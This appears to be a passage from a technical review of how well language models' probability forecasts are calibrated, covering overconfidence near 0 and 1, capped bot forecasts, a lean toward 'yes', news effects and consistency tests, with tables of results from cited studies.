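In several recent measurements, models' forecasts near 0 and 1 were too extreme. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, that resolved after 1 October 2025. The models received each question and its resolution rules, but no news. Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated of the five, gave 36 events a probability below 10 percent, averaging 5.4 percent, and 19.4 percent of them happened. It gave 20 events a probability above 90 percent, averaging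 94.6 percent, and 70 percent of them happened. Chance alone would produce gaps this large less than 1 percent of the time. If the model had avoided extremes, the events it rated unlikely would have happened less often than it forecast, and those it rated likely would have happened more often.

The figures for GPT-5.2 look far worse but need a correction, because its forecasts don't match its yes-or-no answers. It gave 104 forecasts above 90 percent, and only 34 percent of those events happened. Only one of its 300 forecasts was below 50 percent, so answers that matched them would have been yes nearly every time. Because 60 percent of the questions resolved no, those answers would have been right about 40 percent of the time, but its actual answers were right 65 percent of the time.

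The prompt asked for an answer and then for a confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". GPT-5.2 evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a firm no was recorded as a 95 percent probability of yes. Nel also counted wrong answers, and found that GPT-5.2 was wrong on 28 percent of the answers it gave with more than 90 percent confidence. That is still much too often, but it puts the gap between confidence and accuracy at about 24 points rather than 62. The two counts also conflict for DeepSeek-V3.2.

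*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also reports that models are typically overconfident, especially about events they think likely. The direction of the error depended on the prompt. When the prompt called for a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models assigned a 50 percent probability to events that happened about 80 percent of the time.

Possible signs of too much caution come mostly from comparisons with other forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark of live prediction-market events, and reported results on 1,367 events divided into 72,136 yes-or-no markets. Every model received the same news and current market prices. Many models had small calibration errors, but they took in information more slowly than markets as events neared resolution. A slow model may still forecast 95 percent after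 the price has reached 99, which would look like avoidance of extremes. The lower forecast could also be justified if the traders were overconfident, which can only be checked against the outcomes of near-certain markets.

A floor on probabilities matters when an event has many possible outcomes. Prophet Arena splits the question of who will win the NBA championship into 30 markets, one per team. A model that never goes below 2 percent has to give the 29 teams other than the favorite a combined 58 percent or more. It can then give the favorite at most 42 percent without the probabilities summing to more than 100 percent.

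Models may be overconfident when their evidence is thin and underconfident when it is decisive, which would reconcile these results. Nel's models were given no news and were overconfident. The 2024 system of Halawi and colleagues was given news, and its probabilities were less extreme than the crowd's when the crowd was nearly certain. This explanation is a guess, because the studies used different models and questions. Researchers could test it by giving the same models the same questions with and without a decisive news article.

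### When caution is correct

A model's probability assumes that the model has understood the question. Suppose a forecasting system misreads 4 percent of its questions, through a wrong date, a confused unit or a missed clause in the resolution criteria, and that its answers to those questions are no better than a coin flip. When it arrives at 99.9 percent, the probability that the event will happen is

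0.96 × 0.999 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.979

The system should forecast about 98 percent. The figure drops to 96 percent if misreading usually reverses the answer, as it did for many of GPT-5.2's recorded forecasts on Kalshi questions. It drops further if misread questions are more common among near-certain forecasts than among others. This is likely, because a model that wrongly treats an event as having already happened will give it a probability close to 1.

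This allowance for error can look like avoidance of extremes, but a developer can measure the error rate much more easily than the true rate of rare events. A developer who reads 200 of a system's transcripts and finds eight misread questions can conclude, without waiting for outcomes, that the misreading rate is probably between 2 and 8 percent. The allowance should also vary between questions. A question about whether Wikipedia still lists a record holder is hard to misread, so the argument supports only a small part of o3's cut.

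### Bots that cap their forecasts

Some bot makers apply the same allowance to every question with a cap, which replaces any forecast beyond a limit, such as 3 or 97 percent, with the limit itself. Under the logarithmic score, a bot that would have said 99.9 percent but is capped at 97 loses about 3 points each time the event happens and gains 340 points each time it does not. The cap raises the bot's average score if more than one in 116 of those forecasts is wrong. With the 4 percent misreading rate, about one in 48 would be wrong, and the cap would add about 4 points per question. Metaculus reports that GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, beat its peers by an average of 19 points per question, so one uncapped miss could cancel the gains from 18 questions.

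Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its fall 2025 tournament, and 39 developers responded, 29 of them prize winners (grace_mclain, 2026, *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*). About 11 of the winners (38 percent) capped their forecasts. Among the winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with score, the strongest of any habit in the survey. Of the top 15 winners, 47 percent used a cap, compared with 29 percent of the lower half.

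Those percentages amount to about seven cappers in the top group and four in the lower one, so the gap would nearly disappear if two bots had answered differently. A correlation of 0.48 among 29 bots is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.72, and the strongest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate. In Metaculus' spring 2026 survey, capping had a correlation of −0.03 with average score among 41 bots, including non-winners.

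Even a solid correlation would not show that caps raise scores, because makers who add a cap may also be the ones who read their logs, fix date errors and have already lost points to an overconfident forecast. But caps are easy to test without a survey. A cap changes only the number a bot submits, so anyone with the stored forecasts of the uncapped bots could apply a cap to them and score them again.

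Caps also hide the bias that researchers want to measure, and prompts can have a similar effect. The standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots asks for a final answer in the form "Probability: ZZ%", from 0 to 100. A model that fills in two digits can output 0 or 1 percent but not 0.2 percent, so a lack of forecasts between 0 and 1 percent may come from the template rather than the model.

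## Leaning toward "yes"

Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign by the end of June, and the evidence supports a probability of 20 percent. Several models could answer 30 percent for different reasons.

An acquiescent model overestimates the probability of whatever statement it is given. If asked instead whether the minister will still be in office, it would answer 90 percent when 80 percent is warranted. The term comes from survey research, where it describes people's habit of agreeing with whatever a question asserts.

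A model with the wrong base rate overestimates how often questions of this kind resolve yes. It would give the minister a 30 percent chance of leaving and a 70 percent chance of staying. These add up to 100 percent, but both are wrong.

A model that overweights news reads several articles about a possible resignation and treats the rumors as strong evidence. It would also answer 70 percent to the reversed question if it read the same articles.

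All of these models lean toward yes, but rewording the question would help only the acquiescent one. Hedging on questions that rarely resolve yes also produces a lean toward yes, and it too leaves the answers to the original and reworded questions consistent.

### Twelve models and 31 questions

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clear lean toward "yes" in language models' forecasts. The study used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in which 925 people made forecasts between October 2023 and January 2024. Twelve models answered each question three times, within 48 hours of its opening. The main aim was to test whether the models' median forecast could match the human median. It nearly did, with a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.19 for the humans.

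The 1,007 forecasts averaged 57.35 percent, with a median of 60. Only 14 of the 31 questions, or 45 percent, resolved yes, so the forecasts were about 12 points too high on average. If the models' median forecasts were too high by the same amount, that bias added about 0.015 to their Brier score of 0.20.

The statistical test is weaker than it looks. Schoenegger and colleagues report that the mean forecast was significantly above 50 percent, with a t statistic of 86.20, but their mean, standard deviation and sample size give about 11. The published figure is probably a mistake, since a test against 0 percent would give a value near 86. A t statistic of 11 would still be very strong evidence if the 1,007 forecasts were independent, but they cover only 31 questions.

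A test against 50 percent also can't show a bias toward yes, since an average forecast of 57 percent would be unbiased if 57 percent of the questions resolved yes. A calibrated forecaster with that average would expect about 18 of 31 questions to resolve yes, and would see 14 or fewer do so roughly one time in ten. The comparison with outcomes therefore suggests a lean toward yes but doesn't establish one.

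Schoenegger and colleagues plotted each model's forecasts separately and found that the strength of the lean varied. The published scores do not show which model leaned most. Falcon-180B had the smallest calibration error (0.027) and Coral the largest (0.212), but this measure squares the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, which removes their direction. Coral was also the only model that was reliably less accurate than any other.

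They suggested acquiescence as a possible cause, but they cannot test this with their data because they asked every question in one wording. A model that agrees with statements and a model that overrates the chance of newsworthy events would both have produced an average of 57 percent. Wrongly assuming that half the questions would resolve yes would account for only five points of the lean. Hedging does not explain the result, because pulling forecasts toward 50 percent would not normally lift their average above that.

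Reversing a random half of the questions would have helped separate acquiescence from a wrong assumption about the base rate. About half of the resulting set would have resolved yes, whatever the original share, so the effect of a wrong base-rate assumption would have averaged out. Acquiescence would still have pushed the average forecast above 50 percent.

### Asking the question and its opposite

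A more direct test is the negation pair. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to an event and 0.55 to its opposite. The two must sum to 1, but these sum to 1.15. If the wording raises both answers by the same amount w, and the model's implied belief is q, then

0.60 = q + w

0.55 = (1 − q) + w

Adding the two lines gives 1.15 = 1 + 2w, so w is 0.075. Subtracting it from 0.60 gives an implied belief of 0.525.

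The assumption that the wording raises both answers equally matters more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For answers of 0.10 and 0.98, the same arithmetic gives a belief of 6 percent. If the wording instead adds an equal amount to the log odds of each answer, the belief is about 4.5 percent. In the example of 0.60 and 0.55, both methods give about 52.5 percent.

The test can be run without knowing outcomes, but it detects only the part of the lean that comes from wording. A model that gives 40 percent to an event whose probability should be 15 percent, and 60 percent to its opposite, still passes.

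Researchers also have to average over many pairs or many runs, because a single pair is too noisy to show much. With the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.20 in Murphy's example, the sum of two answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.28, almost twice the excess of 0.15 in the example above.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did this with 16 models and 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, projects, business, policy and health. In one version of a scenario, a model estimated the chance that a student would pass an exam, and in the other, the chance that the student would not. They then added the two percentages and subtracted 100.

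Fourteen models had average sums above 100, ranging from 104.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 116.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. By the arithmetic above, the wording raised each of their answers by about 2 to 8 points. Two Claude models had average sums below 100, 94.9 for Opus 4.6 and 92.3 for Sonnet 4.6, so the wording lowered each of Sonnet's answers by nearly four points.

Cho and Koshiyama's results are better evidence for acquiescence in most models than for optimism. They call a model optimistic when its probabilities of passing and failing add up to more than 100%. But a consistently optimistic model would raise the probability of passing and lower the probability of failing by the same amount, so the sum would still be exactly 100%. A higher sum means the model gave too much probability to the two outcomes together, which is what acquiescence produces.

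They also ran scenarios that stated the rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25 percent. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the sums came to 100. This rules out a simple failure of arithmetic, but it does not show that providing base rates would remove acquiescence in forecasting, where nobody can supply the exact probability of the event.

The scenarios also had reasonable answers between 20 and 80 percent. For many forecasting questions, the right forecast is below 20 percent, and an upward shift of five points would double a forecast of 5 percent. Whether the shift stays that large near 0 is unknown.

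### Answering yes or no instead of giving a number

Several tests of acquiescence ask models for a plain "yes" or "no", which is a different task from stating a probability. Suppose ten events each have a 30 percent chance of happening. A good forecaster would answer "no" to all ten, but would give probabilities that average 30 percent if asked for them. About three of the events will happen, but "no" is still the best answer to each question, so the ten noes do not indicate a lean toward "no".

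Yes-or-no answers also hide some biases and magnify others. An upward bias of five points turns a 48 percent forecast into 53 percent and flips the answer to "yes," but it doesn't change the answer when the forecast is 20 percent. A model may be biased toward the word "no" without a corresponding bias in the probabilities it writes.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models nine classification tasks based on legal documents: seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The models decided, for example, whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun phrased each item as a choice between two options, as a plain yes-or-no question, and with "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree".

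In English, changing the choice into a yes-or-no question made all five models reject the statement more often, with rejections rising by 31 to 203 percent. In German and Polish, the models' answers shifted in different directions. Braun concludes that in English the models favor the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

The counts for the "disagree" wording do not fit that conclusion. With this wording, "no" means that the model accepts the statement. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 2,915 of the 3,394 English statements when it chose between two options, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to the disagree question 2,915 times. It did so 1,390 times, about half as often, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency requires. Braun reports a 190 percent rise in Llama's "no" answers by comparing the 1,390 with 479, the number of statements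 the model originally rejected.

Braun's counts also allow a rough check of whether a model answers a question and its negation consistently. If it does, its shares of "yes" to "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" should sum to 100 percent.

| Model, English items | "Yes" to agree | "Yes" to disagree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
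| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this pair, four of the five models answered "yes" too often and GPT-4o was almost consistent. The table is not clean evidence of acquiescence, because "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is an awkward question and Llama-3.3-70B may have misread it. But the table does not support a general preference for "no". Part of the shift from the two-option question may have occurred because that question always listed the accepting option first. Many of the additional rejections were also correct.

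Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* by using items with known answers. They tested 29 models on 14,320 English prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". In one prompt, a person is probably going to a party, and the model must judge whether it is true that the person might be there. In another, it must judge whether this is false. Hasan and colleagues measured lean as a model's accuracy on items where "yes" is correct minus its accuracy on items where "no" is correct. Scores range from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes".

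Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". The direction changed even between sizes of the same model family. Qwen3 scored +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Only nine models did better than chance on both kinds of item. Seven of those leaned toward "no", though two of the seven did so by less than 0.15. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the scores describe immediate answers. Most forecasting systems let the model reason first.

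The table compares nine models tested on both this benchmark and OptimismBench. Five of them lean in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. The last six rows come from Cho and Koshiyama's separate tests of smaller open models.

| Model | Lean in yes-or-no answers (Hasan and colleagues) | Sum of the two probabilities (Cho and Koshiyama) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.34, toward "no" | 113.1 |
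| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.32, toward "no" | 106.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10, toward "yes" | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.53, toward "yes" | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.57, toward "no" | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.28, toward "yes" | 102.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.39, toward "no" | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51, toward "no" | 118.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03, toward "yes" | 121.9 |

The two benchmarks differ in subject, settings and answer format, so the reversals may have several causes. But five reversals among nine models is about what chance would produce, so a model's yes-or-no answers are not a sound basis for inferring whether its forecasts lean toward "yes".

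When a model lacks relevant knowledge, its answers can also depend almost entirely on the lean. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) measured the lean in forecasts of scientific results on a similar scale, from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). GPT-4o scored −0.6, GPT-5.4 scored +0.2 and the most yes-leaning model scored +0.8. Corrected for the lean, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 0.499, about the same as guessing (0.50).

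Hasan and colleagues also found that the wording of a negated question affects models' answers. Across the 29 models, accuracy was 52.3 percent on questions such as "Is it incorrect that" and 33.6 percent on questions such as "Is it not correct that". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5 percent of the first kind and 84.5 percent of the second. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that" often invites agreement. A forecasting pair should therefore reverse the event itself, as in "Will the minister resign by 30 June?" and "Will the minister stay in office through 30 June?" The writer should also check that exactly one of the two questions will resolve yes. "Will the team win?" and "Will the team lose?" could both resolve no if the match can end in a draw.

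### Not knowing how rarely questions resolve yes

People write forecasting questions about events that would be news, and most of these events do not happen before the deadline. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 30 percent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes. In the question sets above, the share ranges from 12 percent for Murphy's market questions to 45 percent for the tournament that Schoenegger and colleagues used.

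Suppose 30 percent of questions resolve yes, but a forecaster starts from 50 percent and then weighs the evidence for each question correctly. Every forecast will be too high by 0.85 in log odds, so an event that should get 10 percent gets 21, and one that should get 70 gets 84. An intercept of −0.85 corrects this, but it would make accurate forecasts too low on a set in which half the questions resolve yes.

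Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the lean on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, far more than 31. Three models made forecasts from each question's title and background, without news. The average forecast minus the average outcome was +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude Sonnet and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given the spread implied by their Brier scores, even the smallest of these is about four standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. GPT-4o leaned toward "yes" here, although it strongly favored "no" on the scientific items.

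Spiro also found that events the models gave about a 50 percent chance typically happened less than half the time. This distinguishes the result from hedging, which doesn't change forecasts that should be 50 percent.

Leakage is the main weakness of this backtest, since the questions resolved between 2019 and 2025 and the models may have seen some answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27 percent of questions on which all three models were both correct and nearly certain. A model that has memorized an outcome makes almost no error, so leakage would shrink the measured lean. If the flagged questions contributed nothing to the lean, it would be about 16 points for GPT-4o, 10 for Claude Sonnet and 19 for Gemini on the remaining 414. These figures are probably too high, because the filter also removes questions that the models got right without having seen the answers.

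Either acquiescence or a wrong base rate could explain Spiro's result, and Spiro did not reverse the questions, which would have helped separate the two. In OptimismBench, the wording raised answers by 2 to 8 points, while Spiro's models leaned toward "yes" by 7 to 14. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that acquiescence explains only part of the lean Spiro found.

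The lean toward "yes" seems avoidable, since *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* describes Godzin's bot as well calibrated. The bot's prompt gave a base rate, but it also warned against overconfidence, so the base rate may not explain the good calibration.

### News and rumors about the event

News coverage favors events over their absence. Journalists write when a minister may resign but rarely when one is carrying on as usual. A search for articles about a question therefore returns mostly reasons to think that something will happen.

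Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured the effect on 500 resolved ForecastBench market questions, of which 15 percent resolved yes. They ran small open models with and without articles from a collection of 17.4 million, limited to those a web crawler had saved before the forecast date. The study tested whether fabricated articles could manipulate forecasts, but the models leaned strongly toward yes in the runs with only genuine news.

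| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news, base-rate prompt and stricter article filter | 39% | 0.184 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 |

Even without news, Qwen's forecasts were 18 points too high, which is consistent with a wrong base rate, hedging or acquiescence. News added another 16 points. It also made the model slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but the model's Brier score became much worse.

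Higher forecasts overall, the lean toward "yes", account for nine tenths of the loss from adding news. A Brier score includes the square of the average error, which is 0.18² = 0.03 without news and 0.34² = 0.12 with it. Subtracting those squares leaves scores of about 0.127 and 0.134. A fixed downward correction for this set could have removed that part of the loss, but extremizing alone would not.

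Lu and Zhang also added five artificial, balanced articles on the topic of each question. These should not have changed the average forecast much, yet they raised it by 2.9 to 7.0 points, depending on the forecaster. So part of the effect may come from the presence of coverage rather than its content. The average forecast also rose with the number of articles, from 20 percent with none to 46 percent with three to five, but this is weaker evidence because likely events may attract more coverage. The models were small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may weigh articles better.

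Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 150 market questions from the first half of 2025. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June. Without news, a model answered "no" with 0.85 confidence. After reading headlines that tariffs were likely to rise to 150 percent, it answered "yes" with 0.65 confidence. The tariffs did not rise that far by the deadline. Reports of record highs also moved a model from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" on whether the S&P 500 would close above a certain level.

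News can also push forecasts down. On a question about when applications would open for MATS, an academic program, the model received articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its correct "yes" to a wrong "no". Overall, news raised GPT-5's accuracy from 63 to 66 percent and lowered that of the other three models by two to four points. Karkar and Chopra chose their examples to illustrate types of error and do not report average forecasts, so the study shows how rumors can make models lean toward "yes" but not how often this happens.

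Their Brier scores also contain an error that could be mistaken for a lean toward yes. GPT-4.1 answered 88 percent of geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its recorded probabilities had matched its answers, its score could not have exceeded 0.34. The likely cause is the mix-up that affected GPT-5.2 in Nel's study, which turned a firm "no" into a high probability of yes. Checking that the recorded probability falls on the same side of 50 percent as the answer would catch most such cases.

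The effect of news is smaller on some topics. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) compares model forecasts with Polymarket prices on whether Russia would capture particular territory. Without news, the models' probabilities averaged 2.0 points above the market price, and English-language news raised this gap to 3.4 points. The market prices were themselves about 3.5 points too high compared with what happened, so the models' error against outcomes was probably larger than their gap from the market. Only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved yes, too few to measure the models' calibration directly.

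When a forecasting system runs its own searches, the news it finds can make it fail the negation-pair test without any acquiescence. A search for "Will the minister resign?" may find rumors of a resignation, while a search for "Will the minister stay in office?" may find statements of support. Each forecast could be reasonable given the articles the system found, and the two could still sum to more than 1. To isolate acquiescence, a researcher has to give the model the same articles for both questions. Running the pair again without articles would show how much the news adds to the lean toward "yes", and any lean that remained after removing the wording effect would suggest a wrong base rate or hedging. None of these studies ran all of these conditions on questions with known outcomes.

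## Changing answers when the wording changes

A forecaster shows framing sensitivity if it gives different probabilities to questions that mean the same thing, or if its probabilities for logically related questions cannot all be right. Negation pairs are one way to detect such contradictions. Acquiescence, a lean toward yes, is a special case of framing sensitivity. Wording can also push some answers up and others down, so that the errors cancel on average and no overall lean appears. *More or Less Wrong* (2025), a study of simple numerical comparisons, uses "framing effects" only for shifts in a predictable direction. The broader definition suits forecasting because a ten-point error in either direction misleads someone who asks a single question.

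### New information, mismatched questions and chance

Two questions that always have the same answer can contain different information. "Will the minister resign by 30 June?" and "Will the minister, whose own party wants her gone, resign by 30 June?" resolve the same way, but the second includes evidence that she will. A model that raises its forecast because of that evidence is updating properly.

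A threshold can also carry information. People rarely ask whether a candidate will win by at least 5 points unless the candidate is ahead. A model that sees only this question may reasonably estimate a higher chance of the candidate winning than if it saw only a question about a 1-point win. To remove this difference, a researcher can provide the same background and polls with both questions.

Some supposedly equivalent questions are not equivalent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The deadline in its title is "before 2030", but its resolution criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. A paraphrase of the title alone would therefore cover a period one year shorter, and a model would be right to give it a lower probability.

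The remaining differences include chance variation between runs. With the scatter in Murphy's WorldAtlas example, a researcher would need about 63 runs of each wording to reliably detect a ten-point framing effect on one question. A researcher who tests many questions needs fewer runs of each, but the average then shows only the shift that the questions share.

### Four kinds of test

The table gives one example of each common test. The model answers every question in a separate session, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

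| Test | Questions | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Will Cavendish bananas fall below 50% of global exports by 2035? Will their share of exports drop under 50% before 2035? | Equal | 40%, 70% |
| Negation | Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035? Will half or fewer be women? | Sum to 1 | 50%, 70% |
| Exclusive outcomes | Will the candidate fail to win? Win by less than 5 points? Win by 5 or more? | Sum to 1 | 50%, 40%, 35% |
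| Nested events | Will the candidate win by at least 1 point? By at least 5? | Second no higher than the first | 40%, 50% |

The banana and Senate questions come from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). The nested example comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues).

Each test misses some biases. A forecaster that pulls every answer toward 50 percent, by the amount that a slope of 1.73 would correct, still gives equal answers to paraphrases and keeps nested events in order. Its negation pairs still sum to 1, because 60 and 40 percent become 56 and 44. Only the test on exclusive outcomes reveals the hedging, and it needs at least three outcomes. Warranted probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent become 56, 38 and 22, which sum to 116. A forecaster that always answers 50 percent also passes the paraphrase,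 negation and nested tests.

### Early results

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions that would mostly resolve years later, so they could check the answers only for consistency. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100 percent, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 points in 10.9 percent of 175 cases, compared with 52.6 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's answers to paraphrases of the same question differed by more than 20 points in 12.5 percent of 104 cases. When the researchers instead asked the identical question four times, randomness explained less than a fifth of these large violations. They took the median of several runs and supplied no news, so their results contain much less randomness than a single run with search would.

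Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found the opposite of acquiescence. They asked Google's PaLM 2 about events on GleanGen, a prediction market for Google employees, and about the opposite of each event. Its forecasts averaged 25 percent for the events and about 60 percent for their opposites, so the pairs summed to about 86 percent instead of 100. If the wording lowered both answers equally, each was about 7 points too low. Correcting for this gives an average forecast of 32.5 percent for the events, almost the same as the human market's 32.8.

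The bias made PaLM 2 look better than it was. Most of the events did not happen, so low forecasts scored well. The model's Brier score on the original questions was 0.122, better than the market's 0.133, but it worsened to 0.181 when Pratt and colleagues derived the forecasts from the reversed questions.

### Contradictions as guaranteed profit

The size of the gap between inconsistent probabilities is a poor measure of a contradiction because the same gap matters more near 0 and 100 percent. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 100 percent. Answers of 50 and 60 percent miss that total by ten points, and so do answers of 89 and 1 percent, but the second pair is the more serious contradiction. Paleka and colleagues instead measure contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

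The forecaster's probabilities become the prices of a simulated market maker. A trader may change each price, and earns the logarithm of the new probability of what happened minus the logarithm of the old one. Suppose a model gives 70 percent to a question and 40 percent to its paraphrase. The trader moves both prices to 55.5 percent and earns

if the event happens: ln(0.555/0.70) + ln(0.555/0.40) ≈ 0.095

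if it does not: ln(0.445/0.30) + ln(0.445/0.60) ≈ 0.095

The trader gains 0.095 either way, and no other pair of prices guarantees more. For a negation pair with answers p and q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The measure is about 0.01 for answers of 50 and 60 percent and 0.057 for answers of 89 and 1 percent. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure if it scores 0.01 or more, which allows for some random variation. Because the measure uses the same unit for every test, they could also apply it to more complicated rules, such as the rule that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of A and B together. They used ten rules in all.

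The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, some of them both with and without written reasoning. The questions came from Metaculus, Manifold and news articles, and all had resolved by September 2024. For each consistency rule, a model answered up to 500 sets of related questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase tests. It failed only 18 to 27 percent of the tests where one event implies another, but these rules are easier to satisfy because they forbid errors in only one direction.

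### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. With the profit measure of violations, the correlation was 0.62 on the Metaculus and Manifold questions and 0.49 on the news questions. With a second measure, which compares each violation with the scatter expected from a noisy but coherent forecaster, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Among individual rules, the one about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71 with the profit measure. The negation rule was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

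These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which use the same model, so an observed 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlations may also arise because better models do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The profit measure predicted accuracy only slightly better than this exam, which doesn't test forecasting.

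Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger relation. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a share, measured in standard deviations. In one case a model gave 40 percent to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33 percent to a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67 percent to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they sum to 78.33 percent. To make the three answers agree, at least one must move by about 1.1 points, and the paper uses this minimum change as its measure of incoherence.

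The models' average incoherence across 100 combinations of share and date ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. But some of the models may have seen the returns in training, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both coherent and accurate.

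Coherence was also easier to measure than accuracy. The Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, compared with 101 in coherence. But adding details irrelevant to the return could make forecasts about ten times less coherent, so a model's coherence under one prompt may be a poor guide to its coherence under another.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) examined the relation within a single model, where general ability cannot explain it. In one kind of problem, a model reads reports about a claim and each source's past record. It estimates the probability that the claim is true, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if that source is careful and if it is careless. If the model gives a 70 percent probability that the source is careful, and gives the claim 90 percent if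 the source is careful and 40 percent if it is careless, then its direct estimate of the claim's probability should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75 percent.

In all seven models that Potash tested, the direct answer tended to be less accurate the more it differed from the calculated one, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly because two different answers cannot both be right. A large contradiction is therefore a good warning sign, but agreement does not show that a forecast is accurate.

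Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate contradictions that vary with the wording from those that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average contradiction, 0.26 in log odds, or about 6 percentage points near 50 percent. The persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, whose confidence interval included zero. Potash calculates the persistent part as a root mean square, so it can exceed the average. Asking several times would therefore help GLM more than Gemini. Each model appears to have answered each wording only once, so the varying part probably mixes the effect of wording with random variation between runs.

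The persistent contradictions mostly varied by question and had no common direction. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were somewhat higher than its calculated ones on average, and Gemini's were somewhat lower.

### GPT-5.1 with web search

Potash's problems give the model all the evidence in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues instead ran coherence tests on real forecasting questions, using GPT-5.1 with a search tool limited to news from before each question's release. Their test set has 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026.

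For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its opposite, a nested series of questions and, where possible, a set of mutually exclusive outcomes. A language model then rejected faulty variants. The researchers checked 50 approved groups of each kind by hand and found no errors, though the error rate for each kind could still be as high as about 6 percent.

The table shows GPT-5.1's violations before any correction. The typical miss is the square root of the squared error, and the overall figures weight market and dataset questions equally.

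| Questions | Negation, squared error | Typical miss | Exclusive outcomes, squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.047 | 22 points | 0.224 | 47 points |
| Market | 0.077 | 28 points | 0.120 | 35 points |
| Dataset | 0.016 | 13 points | 0.328 | 57 points |

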